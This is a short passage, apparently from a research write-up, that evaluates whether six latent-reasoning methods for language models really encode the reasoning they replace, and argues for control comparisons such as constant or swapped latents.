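They applied this and three related measures to six methods. The three methods without training failed on all four measures, and their latents did not encode the reasoning they were supposed to replace. The three trained methods generally did better as substitutes, and the measures could distinguish between methods that had similar accuracy. A positive score still needs a control, because a vector without relevant content can be much better than nothing. RoT answers 43% of problems with a constant in its latent positions and 1% with nothing there. Comparing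 each latent with one from another problem would show how much of the score comes from the latent's content.
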